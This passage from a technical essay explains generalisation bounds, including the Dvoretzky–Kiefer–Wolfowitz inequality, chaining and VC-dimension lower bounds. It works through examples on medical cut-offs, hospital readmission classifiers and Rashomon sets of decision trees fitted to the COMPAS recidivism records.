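Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a version of it in 1956, and Pascal Massart established the constants shown here in 1990. For 1,000 measurements the half-width is 0.043. Getting the same half-width from the 1971 inequality would take about 70,000 measurements.

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's bound for a single t, so covering infinitely many values of t does not weaken the bound. This is because the errors at nearby values of t are almost the same. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, tracks the number of sampled measurements below t as t decreases. After a suitable rescaling, this number is a martingale, a random path whose expected next value always equals its current one. Doob's maximal inequality bounds the highest point of such a path as tightly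 as Markov's inequality bounds a single value. The union bound instead adds a separate chance of failure for each of the 2,001 labellings.

The inequality does not apply directly to the risk of a cut-off, because the risk also depends on the labels. As t rises, the rule misses more patients who have the disease but raises fewer false alarms. The risk is the share of patients missed plus the share falsely flagged, so it can fall and then rise again, which a distribution function cannot do.

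Each share on its own does behave like a distribution function. For the missed patients, we can keep the measurements of everyone with the disease and set everyone else's to infinity. The share of the population at or below t is then the share that the rule misses. For the false alarms, we can keep the measurements of everyone without the disease, set everyone else's to minus infinity, and take the share above t. If we apply the inequality to each share with a failure probability of 2.5 percent, each half-width is 0.047, and the half-width for the risk is at most their sum, 0.094. This is less than a third of the 0.31 from the 1971 inequality. For 100,000 patients, the sum is 0.0094.

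### Which cut-offs the bounds leave unseparated

To see what these half-widths mean for the choice of a cut-off, we can invent a source of patients for which we know the true risk of every cut-off. The measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Of the patients above 50, 80 percent have the disease, and of those below 50, 20 percent do. Even the best cut-off, 50, has a true risk of 0.20, because the measurement does not fully predict the disease. The risk rises by 0.006 for each point we move the cut-off away from 50, and it reaches 0.50 at 0 and 100, where the rule gives everyone the same answer.

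With 1,000 patients and the 1971 inequality, the unseparated set extends two half-widths, or 0.62, above the lowest empirical risk, but the true risks span only 0.30. The set therefore contains every cut-off, including the rule that calls everyone positive. With 100,000 patients, two half-widths are 0.073, and the set contains the cut-offs from about 38 to 62.

Applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to missed patients and false alarms shrinks the set to about 19–81 for 1,000 patients and 47–53 for 100,000. These ranges assume that the empirical risks equal the true ones. In real samples of 1,000, the ends of the range would typically shift by a few points.

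So most of the set at 100,000 patients, and much of it at 1,000, is there only because the 1971 inequality is loose. But a uniform bound can't be arbitrarily narrow. In about 5 percent of samples of 1,000 patients, the empirical risk of the rule that calls everyone positive differs from 0.50 by more than 0.031. For this source and sample size, a half-width that holds for all cut-offs with 95 percent confidence must therefore be at least about 0.031.

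### Nearby cut-offs and local bounds

Cut-offs of 50 and 55 give different answers only for patients with measurements between 50 and 55, who make up 5 percent of the population. The empirical risks of the two cut-offs therefore differ by at most the share of sampled patients in that range, which is about 0.05. A rule that requires a difference of 0.62 cannot tell them apart, whatever the labels are. As with spam filters A and B, the two cut-offs mostly make the same mistakes, which cancel in a direct comparison.

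Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of this because it depends on the variance. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives it in a one-sided form. Using it in both directions, the average of n independent scores is within

√( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) + b ln(2/δ) / (3n)

of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ, where v is an upper limit on the variance of a score and b an upper limit on how far a score can lie from its expected value. Here we can use the same scores of 1, −1 and 0 as in the paired comparison of the medical-image networks. Their variance is at most the disagreement rate, 0.05, and b is at most 1.05. With 1,000 patients, the margin is 0.0205. The true difference in risk is 0.03, and about nine samples in ten would show a difference larger than the margin.

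This calculation covers one pair of cut-offs chosen in advance. Local bounds keep this precision for many models at once by treating models that are close together separately from the rest. Reeve proves a local version of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, in which the one-sided bound for all t in an interval at once is no wider than the standard bound for the least favourable single t. We can apply this separately to the patients with and without the disease whose measurements lie between 50 and t. With 1,000 patients, the comparison with the cut-off of 50 is then accurate to about 0.028 for every cut-off from 50 to 55 simultaneously, which is still just below the true difference of 0.03 between 50 and 55.

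A margin that shrinks as t approaches 50, in line with the variance at each t, would be even better. In *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, Bartl and Mendelson (2023) prove that this is nearly possible. They divide the values of t into bands, so that F(t) is between 1/4 and 1/2 in the first, between 1/8 and 1/4 in the next, and so on. The variance is roughly constant within a band, and a single inequality covers the whole band. The union bound then has to cover only the bands. Their number grows like log n, so the union bound adds a term of order log log n, which is 1.9 for n = 1,000 and 2.4 for n = 100,000. They also show that no proof can avoid this term, because each band is another chance for an unusually large error.

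How much a local bound helps depends on how quickly the risk rises around the best cut-off. In the source above, the chance of disease jumps from 20 to 80 percent at a measurement of 50. In a second source, the chance of disease in percent equals the measurement, so 30 percent of patients with a measurement of 30 have the disease. The best cut-off is again 50, with a true risk of 0.25, but moving the cut-off ten points away adds only 0.01 to the risk, compared with 0.06 in the first source. The table shows which cut-offs each method fails to separate from the best. The last row treats each comparison with 50 separately.

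| Method | Sudden jump, n = 1,000 | Sudden jump, n = 100,000 | Gradual rise, n = 1,000 | Gradual rise, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 inequality | all | 38–62 | all | 23–77 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz, applied twice | 19–81 | 47–53 | 7–93 | 36–64 |
| Bernstein's inequality, compared with 50 | 47.5–52.5 | 49.97–50.03 | 30–70 | 46–54 |

With a hundred times as much data, the smallest difference in risk that Bernstein's inequality can detect falls by a factor of 100 for the sudden jump, from 0.015 to 0.00015, and by a factor of about 22 for the gradual rise, from 0.04 to 0.0018. With the sudden jump, cut-offs with nearly equal risks disagree on very few patients, so the comparison has little noise. With the gradual rise, two cut-offs can disagree on many patients and still have almost the same risk. *Deep learning* (2021) states more generally that faster rates typically arise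 when the variance of the excess loss (the difference between a model's loss and the best model's) is bounded in terms of its expected value.

Looseness in the bound therefore explains only part of the wide range for the gradual source. Cut-offs of 50 and 65 classify 15 percent of patients differently, but the true risk at 65 is only 0.0225 higher. Even a paired test of these two cut-offs alone would miss the difference in slightly more than half of samples of 1,000 patients.

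Local bounds also explain why empirical risk minimisation can work much better than a uniform bound guarantees. In the source with the sudden jump, as the cut-off moves up from 50, each sampled patient it passes adds a mistake with probability 0.8 and removes one with probability 0.2. The same is true moving down. At any sample size, there is therefore a more than 95 percent chance that every cut-off more than ten patients from 50, in either direction, makes more mistakes on the sample than 50 does. In a sample of 1,000, ten patients cover about one point on the scale, which corresponds to an excess risk of 0.006. The 1971 inequality guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 0.62.

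For general classes, researchers get such results by measuring the flexibility of only part of the class. A common measure of flexibility is the Rademacher average, which describes how closely the models in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the sample. *Local Rademacher complexities* restricts the average to a subset of the class, such as functions with small variance, and notes that the local average is always smaller than the global one. According to *Localization of VC Classes* (2016), the consequence for learning is that only the models close to the best one really affect how hard the problem is.

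An older approach adjusts the half-width to each model's error rate. *Some extensions of an inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis* discusses bounds that divide the gap by the square root of the risk. These bounds give a half-width of order 1/n for a model that makes no mistakes and of order 1/√n for one that makes many. Panchenko's *Symmetrization approach to concentration inequalities for empirical processes* proves a related inequality that divides by a combination of the true variance and the variance in the sample. With noisy labels, such adjustments help much less than comparing models directly. The best cut-off in the first source has a risk of 0.20, so the standard deviation of its empirical risk is only a fifth smaller than that of a rule that guesses.

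### Removing the logarithm

For a class of VC dimension d, the 1971 inequality and the Sauer–Shelah lemma give a half-width of order √(d log(n/d)/n). The logarithm appears because the proof counts labellings of the 2n points separately even when they differ on only one point. A technique called chaining removes the logarithm by taking into account how similar the labellings are.

For cut-offs, chaining starts with a few representatives, spaced so that every cut-off disagrees with one of them on at most a quarter of patients. It then adds representatives to reduce this to an eighth, a sixteenth and so on. The error of any cut-off is the error of a coarse representative plus a series of corrections, each from one representative to a closer one. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) describes the general method as bounding the differences between successive approximations and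 adding up the results. Each time the spacing halves, the number of representatives roughly doubles, which adds only a constant to the logarithm in the union bound, while the variance of the corrections halves. Later corrections therefore contribute less and less, and their sum remains of order 1/√n however many steps there are.

The same argument works for other classes if the number of representatives has a bound that does not depend on n. David Haussler proved such a bound for classes of finite VC dimension: if the dimension is d, at most e(d + 1)(2e/u)ᵈ labellings can all differ from one another on at least a share u of the points, however many points there are. According to *Shallow Packings in Geometry* (2014), Richard Dudley was the first to apply Andrey Kolmogorov's idea of chaining to this type of problem, and Haussler later removed a logarithmic factor from Dudley's count. If u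 is so small that labellings need to differ on only one point, Haussler's result reduces to the Sauer–Shelah lemma, up to a factor that depends on d.

*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) credits Michel Talagrand with using chaining to establish the best possible sample size in 1994, and notes that the 1971 bounds were too large by a factor of log(1/ε). The rate √(d/n) that Parikh quotes comes from Talagrand's result. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) start from the equivalent sample size, of order d/ε², in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*.

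A better rate does not guarantee a narrower half-width at a realistic sample size, because the constants in chaining bounds are large. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) compares an explicit chaining bound with an older bound by Vapnik that still contains the logarithm. The chaining bound is narrower only when n exceeds about 10³³⁵ times d. The chaining bound's limit on the expected gap contains a factor of 24/√n, and for 1,000 examples that limit cannot be lower than 0.63 for any class. The constants are still large in more recent work. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* improves the classical chaining bound's term for the error left over at the finest spacing by a factor of four, but the term for the corrections has a constant of 32, up from 10.

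For cut-offs, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality avoids both the logarithm and the large constants. It gives a half-width of about 3/√n at every sample size when applied to missed patients and false alarms. But it relies on cut-offs lying in order along a single scale, and rules that combine several measurements have no such order.

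## A linear classifier with twenty features

For classifiers that combine several measurements, we have to go back to bounds based on the VC dimension. Suppose a hospital records twenty features of each patient and wants to predict which patients will return within a month of going home. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the intercept, and predicts a return if the total is above zero.

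The twenty weights and the intercept make 21 adjustable numbers, and the VC dimension of this class is also 21. To see that it is at least 21, let the features be twenty yes-or-no conditions such as asthma, coded as 1 and 0. Take one patient with none of the conditions and twenty patients who each have a different one. For any labelling of these 21 patients, we can set the intercept to 1/2 or −1/2 to match the label of the patient without conditions, and each weight to 1 or −1 to match the label of the patient with that condition. The dimension is no more than 21 because, by Radon's theorem, any 22 points in twenty dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. No linear classifier can label one group positive and the other negative, because its total would have to be both above zero and not above zero in the overlap.

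### The 1971 inequality for d = 21

The Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that a class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most (2en/d)ᵈ ways. With this number, the inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis gives the half-width

ε = √( 8 (d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

With d = 21, 95 percent confidence and 1,000 patients, the half-width is 0.98, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample could still misclassify 98 percent of all patients. With 100,000 patients the half-width is 0.13, so the classifier with the lowest empirical risk has an excess risk of at most 0.26. Reducing the half-width to 0.03 would take about 2.5 million patients.

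*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) states the chaining bound, which has no logarithm, as follows: the expected value of the largest gap in the class is at most C√((d + 1)/n), and the chance that the largest gap exceeds its expected value by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). For 1,000 patients, moving from the expected value to 95 percent confidence adds at most 0.039. But the paper doesn't specify the constant C, so we can't compute a half-width from this bound.

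We can still find a lower bound on any valid half-width. Suppose every patient is one of the 21 types above, all types are equally common, and a fair coin decides who comes back. Every classifier then has a true risk of 0.5. In a sample of 1,000, one outcome will be slightly more common than the other within each type by chance. Some linear classifier predicts the more common outcome for all 21 types, and its empirical risk is about 0.44 on average. The largest gap between a classifier's true and empirical risk exceeds 0.07 in 5 percent of samples. A half-width that holds for every source with 95 percent confidence must therefore be at least 0.07 for 1,000 patients, and by the same calculation at least 0.007 for 100,000. So the 1971 inequality is too wide by a factor of at most 13 for 1,000 patients and 18 for 100,000.

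### A source that hides the best classifier

A large gap between empirical and true risk does not by itself mean that the hospital will choose badly. In the coin-toss example, every choice is equally good. To show that no method can do well, we need a source in which one classifier is best but we cannot tell which from the sample.

We can get one by biasing the coins. A patient of a given type now comes back with probability (1 + b)/2 or (1 − b)/2, for some small positive b. A separate coin toss for each type decides which probability applies, and the hospital does not see the result. This gives 2²¹ possible sources, about 2.1 million, and each has its own best classifier, which predicts the more likely outcome for every type. Predicting the less likely outcome for one type raises the risk by b/21.

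The hospital sees about n/d patients of each type, or 48 if n = 1,000. Because the directions of the biases are independent, patients of one type provide no information about another. The hospital's best strategy is therefore to predict, for each type, whichever outcome was more common among patients of that type. The number of these patients with the more likely outcome minus the number with the other has a mean of about b(n/d) and a standard deviation of about √(n/d). The hospital therefore predicts the less likely outcome with probability P(Z > b√(n/d)), where Z is a standard normal variable, and the expected excess risk is b times that probability.

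| Probability of the likelier outcome | Chance of a misleading majority | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 45% | 0.009 |
| 52.5% | 37% | 0.018 |
| 55.4% | 23% | 0.025 |
| 60% | 8% | 0.016 |
| 70% | under 1% | 0.001 |

The expected excess risk is largest at an intermediate bias, because each mistake adds little risk when the bias is weak, and the hospital rarely makes mistakes when it is strong. If we write z for b√(n/d), the expected excess risk is √(d/n) × z P(Z > z), and z P(Z > z) reaches its maximum of 0.170 at z = 0.752. For 1,000 patients, the maximum is at b = 0.109, where the hospital gets about five of the 21 types wrong on average.

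*Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2018) proves that this constant is exact. If the class consists of all labellings of d points, the best possible method has a worst-case expected excess risk that approaches 0.16997 × √(d/n) as n/d grows. Unequal frequencies or unequal biases do not make the problem harder in this limit. Every class of VC dimension d can produce all labellings of some set of d points, so the same lower bound applies. For linear classifiers with twenty features, the bound is 0.025 for 1,000 patients and 0.0025 for 100,000.

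The constant is accurate well before the limit. At 50 observations per point, Kontorovich and Pinelis prove a lower bound with a constant of 0.1685. The best earlier result, which they quote, implied a constant of only 0.00087, or an excess risk of about 0.0001 for 1,000 patients. The two also prove that, whatever method the hospital uses, some source makes the excess risk exceed 0.008 in at least 23.8 percent of samples of 1,000.

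For the class of all labellings, empirical risk minimisation predicts the majority label at each point, apart from ties, so it achieves the optimal constant. For a general class the best constant is unknown, and Kontorovich and Pinelis think calculating it exactly is beyond current methods.

### The distance between the ceiling and the floor

For 100,000 patients, the 1971 inequality guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.26, and in the worst case no method can get the expected excess risk below 0.0025. The two figures differ by a factor of about 107. (The first holds with 95 percent confidence and the second is an average, but this matters little at such a distance.)

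Part of this factor, a factor of up to 18, comes from the looseness of the inequality, since a half-width as small as 0.007 might suffice instead of 0.13. The remaining factor of about 6 would be there even with the narrowest possible half-width, because a uniform guarantee has to allow for the chosen classifier looking better than it is by a full half-width while the best classifier looks worse than it is by the same amount. Estimation errors that large occur when the labels are coin tosses, but then all classifiers have the same true error rate, so choosing the wrong one does not increase it.

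Both figures shrink roughly like 1/√n, but the ratio between them grows slightly with more data because of the logarithm in the 1971 inequality. The lower bound confirms that the rate √(d/n) is correct for the worst source, though the hospital's patients may be far easier to classify.

### Indistinguishable sources and distinguishable classifiers

The lower bound concerns pairs of sources, such as two that differ only in the direction of the bias for patients with asthma. With b = 0.109 and about 48 asthma patients in the sample, even the best test is wrong about the source 23 percent of the time. Across all 21 types, the sample is therefore almost never enough to identify which of the 2.1 million sources it came from, or which of the 2.1 million labellings is best.

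Many pairs of classifiers are nevertheless easy to rank. The best classifier and its opposite, which predicts the less likely outcome for every type, differ in true risk by 0.109. All 1,000 patients count in this comparison, instead of 48, and the best classifier makes fewer errors in about 99.97 percent of samples. A classifier that differs from the best one on nine types is wrongly ranked above it in about 1 percent of samples, and one that differs on four types in about 7 percent.

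The formula for paired comparisons from the medical-image example, n ≈ 7.84 × D/Δ², shows the same thing. The best classifier and its opposite disagree about every patient, so the disagreement rate D is 1, the difference in risk Δ is 0.109, and 660 patients are enough to tell them apart. For two classifiers that differ only on asthma patients, both D and Δ are 21 times smaller, so the comparison needs about 14,000 patients.

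Parikh's statement that models are indistinguishable if their risks differ by less than a bound of order √(d/n) therefore fails even on the source that makes √(d/n) unavoidable. Here √(d/n) is 0.145. The risks of the best classifier and its opposite differ by less than that, yet a sample of 1,000 almost always ranks the two correctly. The hospital still cannot find the single best classifier among millions of candidates, most of which have many close neighbours that differ on only one or two types.

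### How label noise changes the rate

The worst case depends on labels that are close to coin tosses. If some linear classifier predicts every outcome correctly, one patient of a given type is enough to determine the prediction for that type, and only types missing from the sample cause mistakes. The hardest source is therefore one with rare types. Suppose nearly all patients have none of the conditions, and each of the other twenty types makes up one patient in a thousand. A sample of 1,000 misses any given rare type with a probability of about 37 percent, in which case the hospital has to guess. The expected risk is 20 × 0.001 × 0.37 × 1/2, or about 0.0037. If we make the rare types a hundred times rarer for a sample of 100,000, the expected risk is 0.000037. A hundred times as much data therefore lowers the floor by a factor of 100 when there is no noise, compared with a factor of 10 when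 there is.

*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) gives the corresponding sample sizes for a target excess risk ε. They are of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε without noise and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in general. No method can improve on either by more than a constant factor, except for some classes with fewer than three models. To lower the floor for its classifiers to 0.01, the hospital would need about 370 patients without noise and about 6,000 with it. For 0.001, it would need about 3,700 and 600,000.

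The guarantees also improve without noise. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) quotes an explicit inequality for this case. The probability that some classifier fits all n examples and has a true risk above ε is at most 2(13/ε)²ᵈ exp(−εn/4). The exponent contains ε instead of ε² because a classifier with a true risk of ε classifies n independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table compares the results for d = 21.

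| | 1,000 patients | 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed excess risk, any noise level (1971 inequality) | no guarantee | 0.26 |
| Unavoidable expected excess risk, worst noise level | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Guaranteed risk, no noise | 0.55 | 0.012 |
| Unavoidable expected risk, no noise | 0.0037 | 0.000037 |

In practice the hospital would fall somewhere between these extremes. If τ is the true risk of the best classifier in the class, the unavoidable excess risk is of order √(τd/n) + d/n. To see where the τ comes from, suppose that 96 percent of patients have no conditions and never come back, while the other twenty types share the remaining 4 percent and have nearly even odds of coming back. The best classifier errs on about 2 percent of all patients. In a sample of 100,000 patients, about 200 belong to each uncertain type. The earlier calculation applies only to the uncertain 4 percent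 and gives an expected excess risk of about 0.0005, a fifth of the figure for the worst noise level.

Noise here can arise even when outcomes are not random. A medical scan may fully determine whether a patient has a disease, but through a rule too complicated for any classifier in the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, where a fixed function outside the class produces all the labels. The number of examples the hospital needs depends on the class's diameter, the largest number of points on which two of its models disagree. If the diameter is a finite number K, the hospital can memorise the labels it has seen, and the number of examples grows like 1/ε, with a factor that depends on d and on the cube root of K. If the diameter is infinite, as it is for linear classifiers on continuous measurements,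 the number still grows like 1/ε². An adversary can spread fixed but irregular labels over so many rare points that hardly any point occurs twice in a sample. Memorising labels is then useless, and the sample looks just as it would if the labels were random.

### Where empirical risk minimisation falls short

The floor √(τd/n) + d/n applies to every method, but empirical risk minimisation does not always reach it. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that its excess risk is at most of order

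√( τ d ln(1/τ) / n ) + d ln(n/d) / n,

leaving out the terms for the confidence level. If τ is a constant such as 0.2, this matches the floor up to a constant factor. For smaller τ there is an extra factor of √ln(1/τ), which is 1.5 for τ = 0.1 and 2.6 for τ = 0.001.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for some classes, this factor is a real disadvantage for every proper method, meaning one that must return a model from the class. Their example has about d/τ points whose correct labels are all positive, but each model labels exactly d of them negative. A proper method must therefore make mistakes on d points, and it does best by choosing the rarest ones. With many points to choose from, some will by chance look rarer in the sample than they are. An improper method can label everything positive. The class was constructed for this proof, so the example does not show that the hospital would lose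 anything by minimising empirical risk over linear classifiers.

Their own improper method relies on disagreements between good models. Suppose two models each have a true risk of 10 percent and disagree on 4 percent of cases. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so the disagreements account for 4 of their combined 20 percentage points of error. The other 16 points come from the 8 percent of cases on which both are wrong. Their error rate on the 96 percent of cases where they agree is therefore 8.3 percent. The method sets the disagreements aside, looks for another such pair of models on the remaining cases, and repeats this until the remaining error rate is low enough for the logarithmic factor not to matter. It then minimises empirical risk separately on the cases where all pairs agree and on the cases where some pair disagrees, and uses the model trained on each group to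 predict new cases in that group.

If the search finds no pair that disagrees often enough, all the near-best models make similar predictions. Their error rates then vary together from sample to sample, so empirical risk minimisation is already accurate enough. This is also why paired tests of the medical-image networks were much more precise than separate intervals.

This method leaves a second term of order ln⁵(n/d) × d/n. Even with a constant of 1, that term is about 9 for the hospital's 100,000 patients, so the method improves the rate but gives no usable guarantee. In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues removed the extra logarithms, which settled the rate at every noise level, up to constants. They treat the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n examples as the corners of a cube. If one label is missing, the known labels leave two possible corners, joined by an edge, and predicting the label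 means choosing one end of that edge. A method that chooses an end for every edge makes a mistake whenever its choice points away from the corner with the true labels. The proof shows that one can choose directions for all edges so that, at every corner, the number of edges pointing away is not large compared with the number of mistakes that the best model in the class makes on that labelling. Averaging such predictions over growing parts of the sample gives a classifier for new cases.

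The constant in their bound is 2 × 10⁸, so for d = 21 the hospital would need more than five billion patients before the bound ruled out any error rate, even without noise. The noise-free case has a much simpler optimal method. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy split the sample into three equal parts, fit a classifier to each with no training errors, and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the classifiers are wrong, and their errors overlap little because they come from separate data. This removes the factor ln(n/d) that proper methods can't avoid in some classes, but the constant in the proof is still 10⁷. These results establish how the error depends on d, n and τ, but one of the older inequalities would give the hospital a better numerical bound.

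### More dimensions than examples

So far the sample has been much larger than d, but with a richer class, d can quickly exceed the sample size. If the twenty features are measurements such as age and blood pressure, the hospital could add their squares and products and fit a linear classifier to the longer list. The VC dimension is then the number of terms, including the intercept.

| Highest degree of the products | VC dimension | Unavoidable expected excess risk, 1,000 patients |
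|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 231 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1,771 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 10,626 | 0.45 |

The last row comes from a formula by Kontorovich and Pinelis, which gives a floor of (1 − n/d)/2 when n ≤ d/2. This floor holds even without label noise. If d points are equally common, a sample of size n contains at most a fraction n/d of them. Any method can only guess the labels of the rest, and if fair coin flips determined those labels, half the guesses will be wrong on average.

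If a class has infinite VC dimension, then however many examples the hospital collects, the class shatters a set of points large enough to bring the formula's floor close to 1/2. Such a class is not learnable, because no method and no sample size guarantee a small excess risk for every source. Conversely, the proof in the section on cut-offs shows that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, which in turn implies that empirical risk minimisation learns the class. In binary classification, finite VC dimension, uniform convergence and learnability are therefore equivalent.

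This equivalence requires a technical condition, which linear classifiers satisfy, to ensure that events such as "some model in the class has a large gap" have a probability. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) proves that the equivalence can fail without it. The paper constructs a chain of nested sets, much like cut-offs. Each set has probability zero, but no event with a probability below one contains them all. The learner returns the first set in the chain that contains all the positive examples it has seen. If every label is positive, it can fit samples of any size perfectly and still be wrong on almost every new example. Earlier constructions of this kind needed an extra assumption from set theory, such as the continuum hypothesis. The equivalence also requires models that give an answer for every input. Uniform convergence can fail for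 models that leave some inputs undefined, although *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) proves that they can still be learned with the usual sample size of order d/ε².

If n is far enough below d, the hospital may not be able to tell whether there is anything to learn. In *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, Shi, Wang and Ma (2026) prove a similar result about comparing two unknown distributions, P and Q, using n observations of each. In a privacy audit, P and Q might be the outputs of a program with and without one person's record. The trade-off function gives, for each rate of false alarms, the lowest rate of misses that any rule for telling P from Q can achieve. The auditor wants to know whether this curve stays above one benchmark or falls below a second, lower one somewhere. Shi and colleagues assume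 that the best rules belong to a known class. If the class has a finite VC dimension, they construct a test that works once the benchmarks are far enough apart for the sample size. If the VC dimension is infinite, the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any such test add up to at least 1 in the worst case, which is no better than ignoring the data.

In the proof, P and Q are distributions on a shattered set of m points. Under P all the points are equally likely. Under Q the points in a secret subset are more likely than the others. Suppose the subset contains half the points, and each of these is three times as likely under Q as a point outside it. A rule that flags the subset then flags 75 percent of the observations from Q and 50 percent of those from P. If observations from P and Q are equally common, the rule's error rate is 37.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for every rule if P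 and Q are the same.

Only points that occur more than once can reveal the subset. Because the subset is random, observations that all differ look like a random selection of points under either distribution. Among n observations there are about n²/(2m) matching pairs, so to hide the difference, the size of the shattered set, m, must be much larger than n², not just larger than n. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, that means a VC dimension well above a million. Using products of up to eight features would give 3.1 million. With 1,000 observations from each distribution and a shattered set of that size, the calculation by Shi and colleagues implies that any test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate misses the difference at least 80 percent of the time.

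Products of up to four features give a shattered set of 10,626 points, about ten times the sample size but far below its square. The 1,000 observations would contain about 47 matching pairs under P and about 59 under Q. A test that counts matching pairs, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would detect the difference about half the time when the sample comes from Q. But about nine in ten of the points would not occur in that sample, so the auditor could learn that a rule with an error rate of 37.5 percent exists and still have almost no idea which rule it is.

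## Decision trees that predict reoffending

A computer can list every small decision tree with yes-or-no features that fits a data set almost as well as the best one. No such list is possible for the linear classifiers that fit a hospital's records almost equally well, because there are infinitely many. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, a program that produces the list for trees, and applies it to several data sets, including criminal records from Broward County, Florida. We can use the list to examine how the near-best trees differ and how many of them the data could rule out.

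### The records and the trees

The records cover 6,907 defendants. The news organisation ProPublica analysed them in 2016 to examine COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and researchers now call the data set COMPAS too. The trees predict whether a person will be arrested within two years of release, which counts as reoffending here. They do not use the COMPAS score. Their inputs are twelve yes-or-no features: one for sex, four for age (under 21, 23, 26 and 46), three for juvenile offences and four for prior offences (none, one, two or three, more than three). Many combinations are impossible (nobody is under 21 but not under 23, for example), which leaves at most 320 profiles. An average of at least 21 people therefore share each profile that occurs.

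A decision tree sorts people by one feature, then sorts each group by another, and so on. The final groups are called leaves, and everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction. To keep trees small, TreeFARMS ranks them by an objective that penalises leaves:

objective = Rₙ + λ × (number of leaves).

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf raises the objective as much as misclassifying 69 more people. The program finds the tree with the lowest objective and then lists every tree whose objective is at most, say, 5 percent higher.

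The program can do this without examining every tree. If the mistakes in a half-built tree's finished leaves, plus the penalty, already exceed the limit, every way of completing the tree will exceed it too, so the program drops all of them at once. It also counts mistakes that no tree can avoid. If 12 of 20 people with the same profile reoffended, every tree is wrong about at least 8 of them. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which presents a newer program, describes how to save more work by calculating the errors of all trees with two levels of questions directly from counts of how often pairs of features occur together.

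The length of the list depends heavily on the settings. The first row of the table comes from *TimberTrek*, a tool for browsing such lists (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). The other rows come from Xin and colleagues.

| Leaf penalty λ | Objective at most this far above the best | Number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 1,365 |
| 0.01 | 10% | about 265,000 |
| 0.005 | 15% | about 10¹² |

Parikh says TreeFARMS found over 1,000 trees within 1 percent of the best on these data. The list of 1,365 trees uses a wider tolerance. If the best tree has four leaves and misclassifies a third of people, 5 percent of its objective is about 1.9 percentage points, or 129 people.

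Common training methods find very few of these trees. TreeFARMS listed 265,000 of them in three seconds. In the same time, a random forest, which grows many trees on random parts of the data, produced about 200 of these trees.

All 1,365 trees use prior offences, and more than half split on them first, but the trees differ in which other features they use. Only 33 use neither age nor sex, and Wang and colleagues imagine an analyst choosing one of these for bail decisions. Whether the analyst can tell if that choice reduces accuracy depends on how well 6,907 records can rank the 33 trees against the others.

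### The Rashomon effect and the tolerance

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same crime. He meant that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate (quoted in Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks but imply different conclusions about how nature produced the data. Later researchers called the set of near-best models the "Rashomon set".

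*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) quotes a definition from outside statistics that requires equally plausible accounts and "the absence of evidence to elevate one above others". A fixed tolerance does not test whether such evidence exists. On 6,907 people, a tolerance of one percentage point admits trees that make up to 69 more mistakes than the best tree. On 6.9 million people, it would admit trees that make up to 69,000 more, even though that much data would be enough to prove many of them worse.

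Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set of models within it probably contains the one with the lowest true risk. They suggest deriving the tolerance from confidence intervals or a generalisation bound, but their main results use one percentage point.

### The tolerance that 6,907 people justify

To apply the union bound we need the number of trees. A tree either stops at a leaf or splits on one of p features and continues with two smaller trees, which can use the other p − 1. If T(p, h) is the number of trees with at most h levels of questions, then

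T(p, h) = 1 + p × T(p − 1, h − 1)², with T(p, 0) = 1.

For three levels this gives 5.3 million trees with ten features and 941 million with twenty, the same numbers as in Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. For the twelve features here it gives 21 million. But these counts ignore the predictions in the leaves. The program chooses those predictions to fit the sample, so the union bound has to cover every possible choice. Replacing each 1 in the formula with a 2 counts the predictions too and raises the total for twelve features to 4.5 billion.

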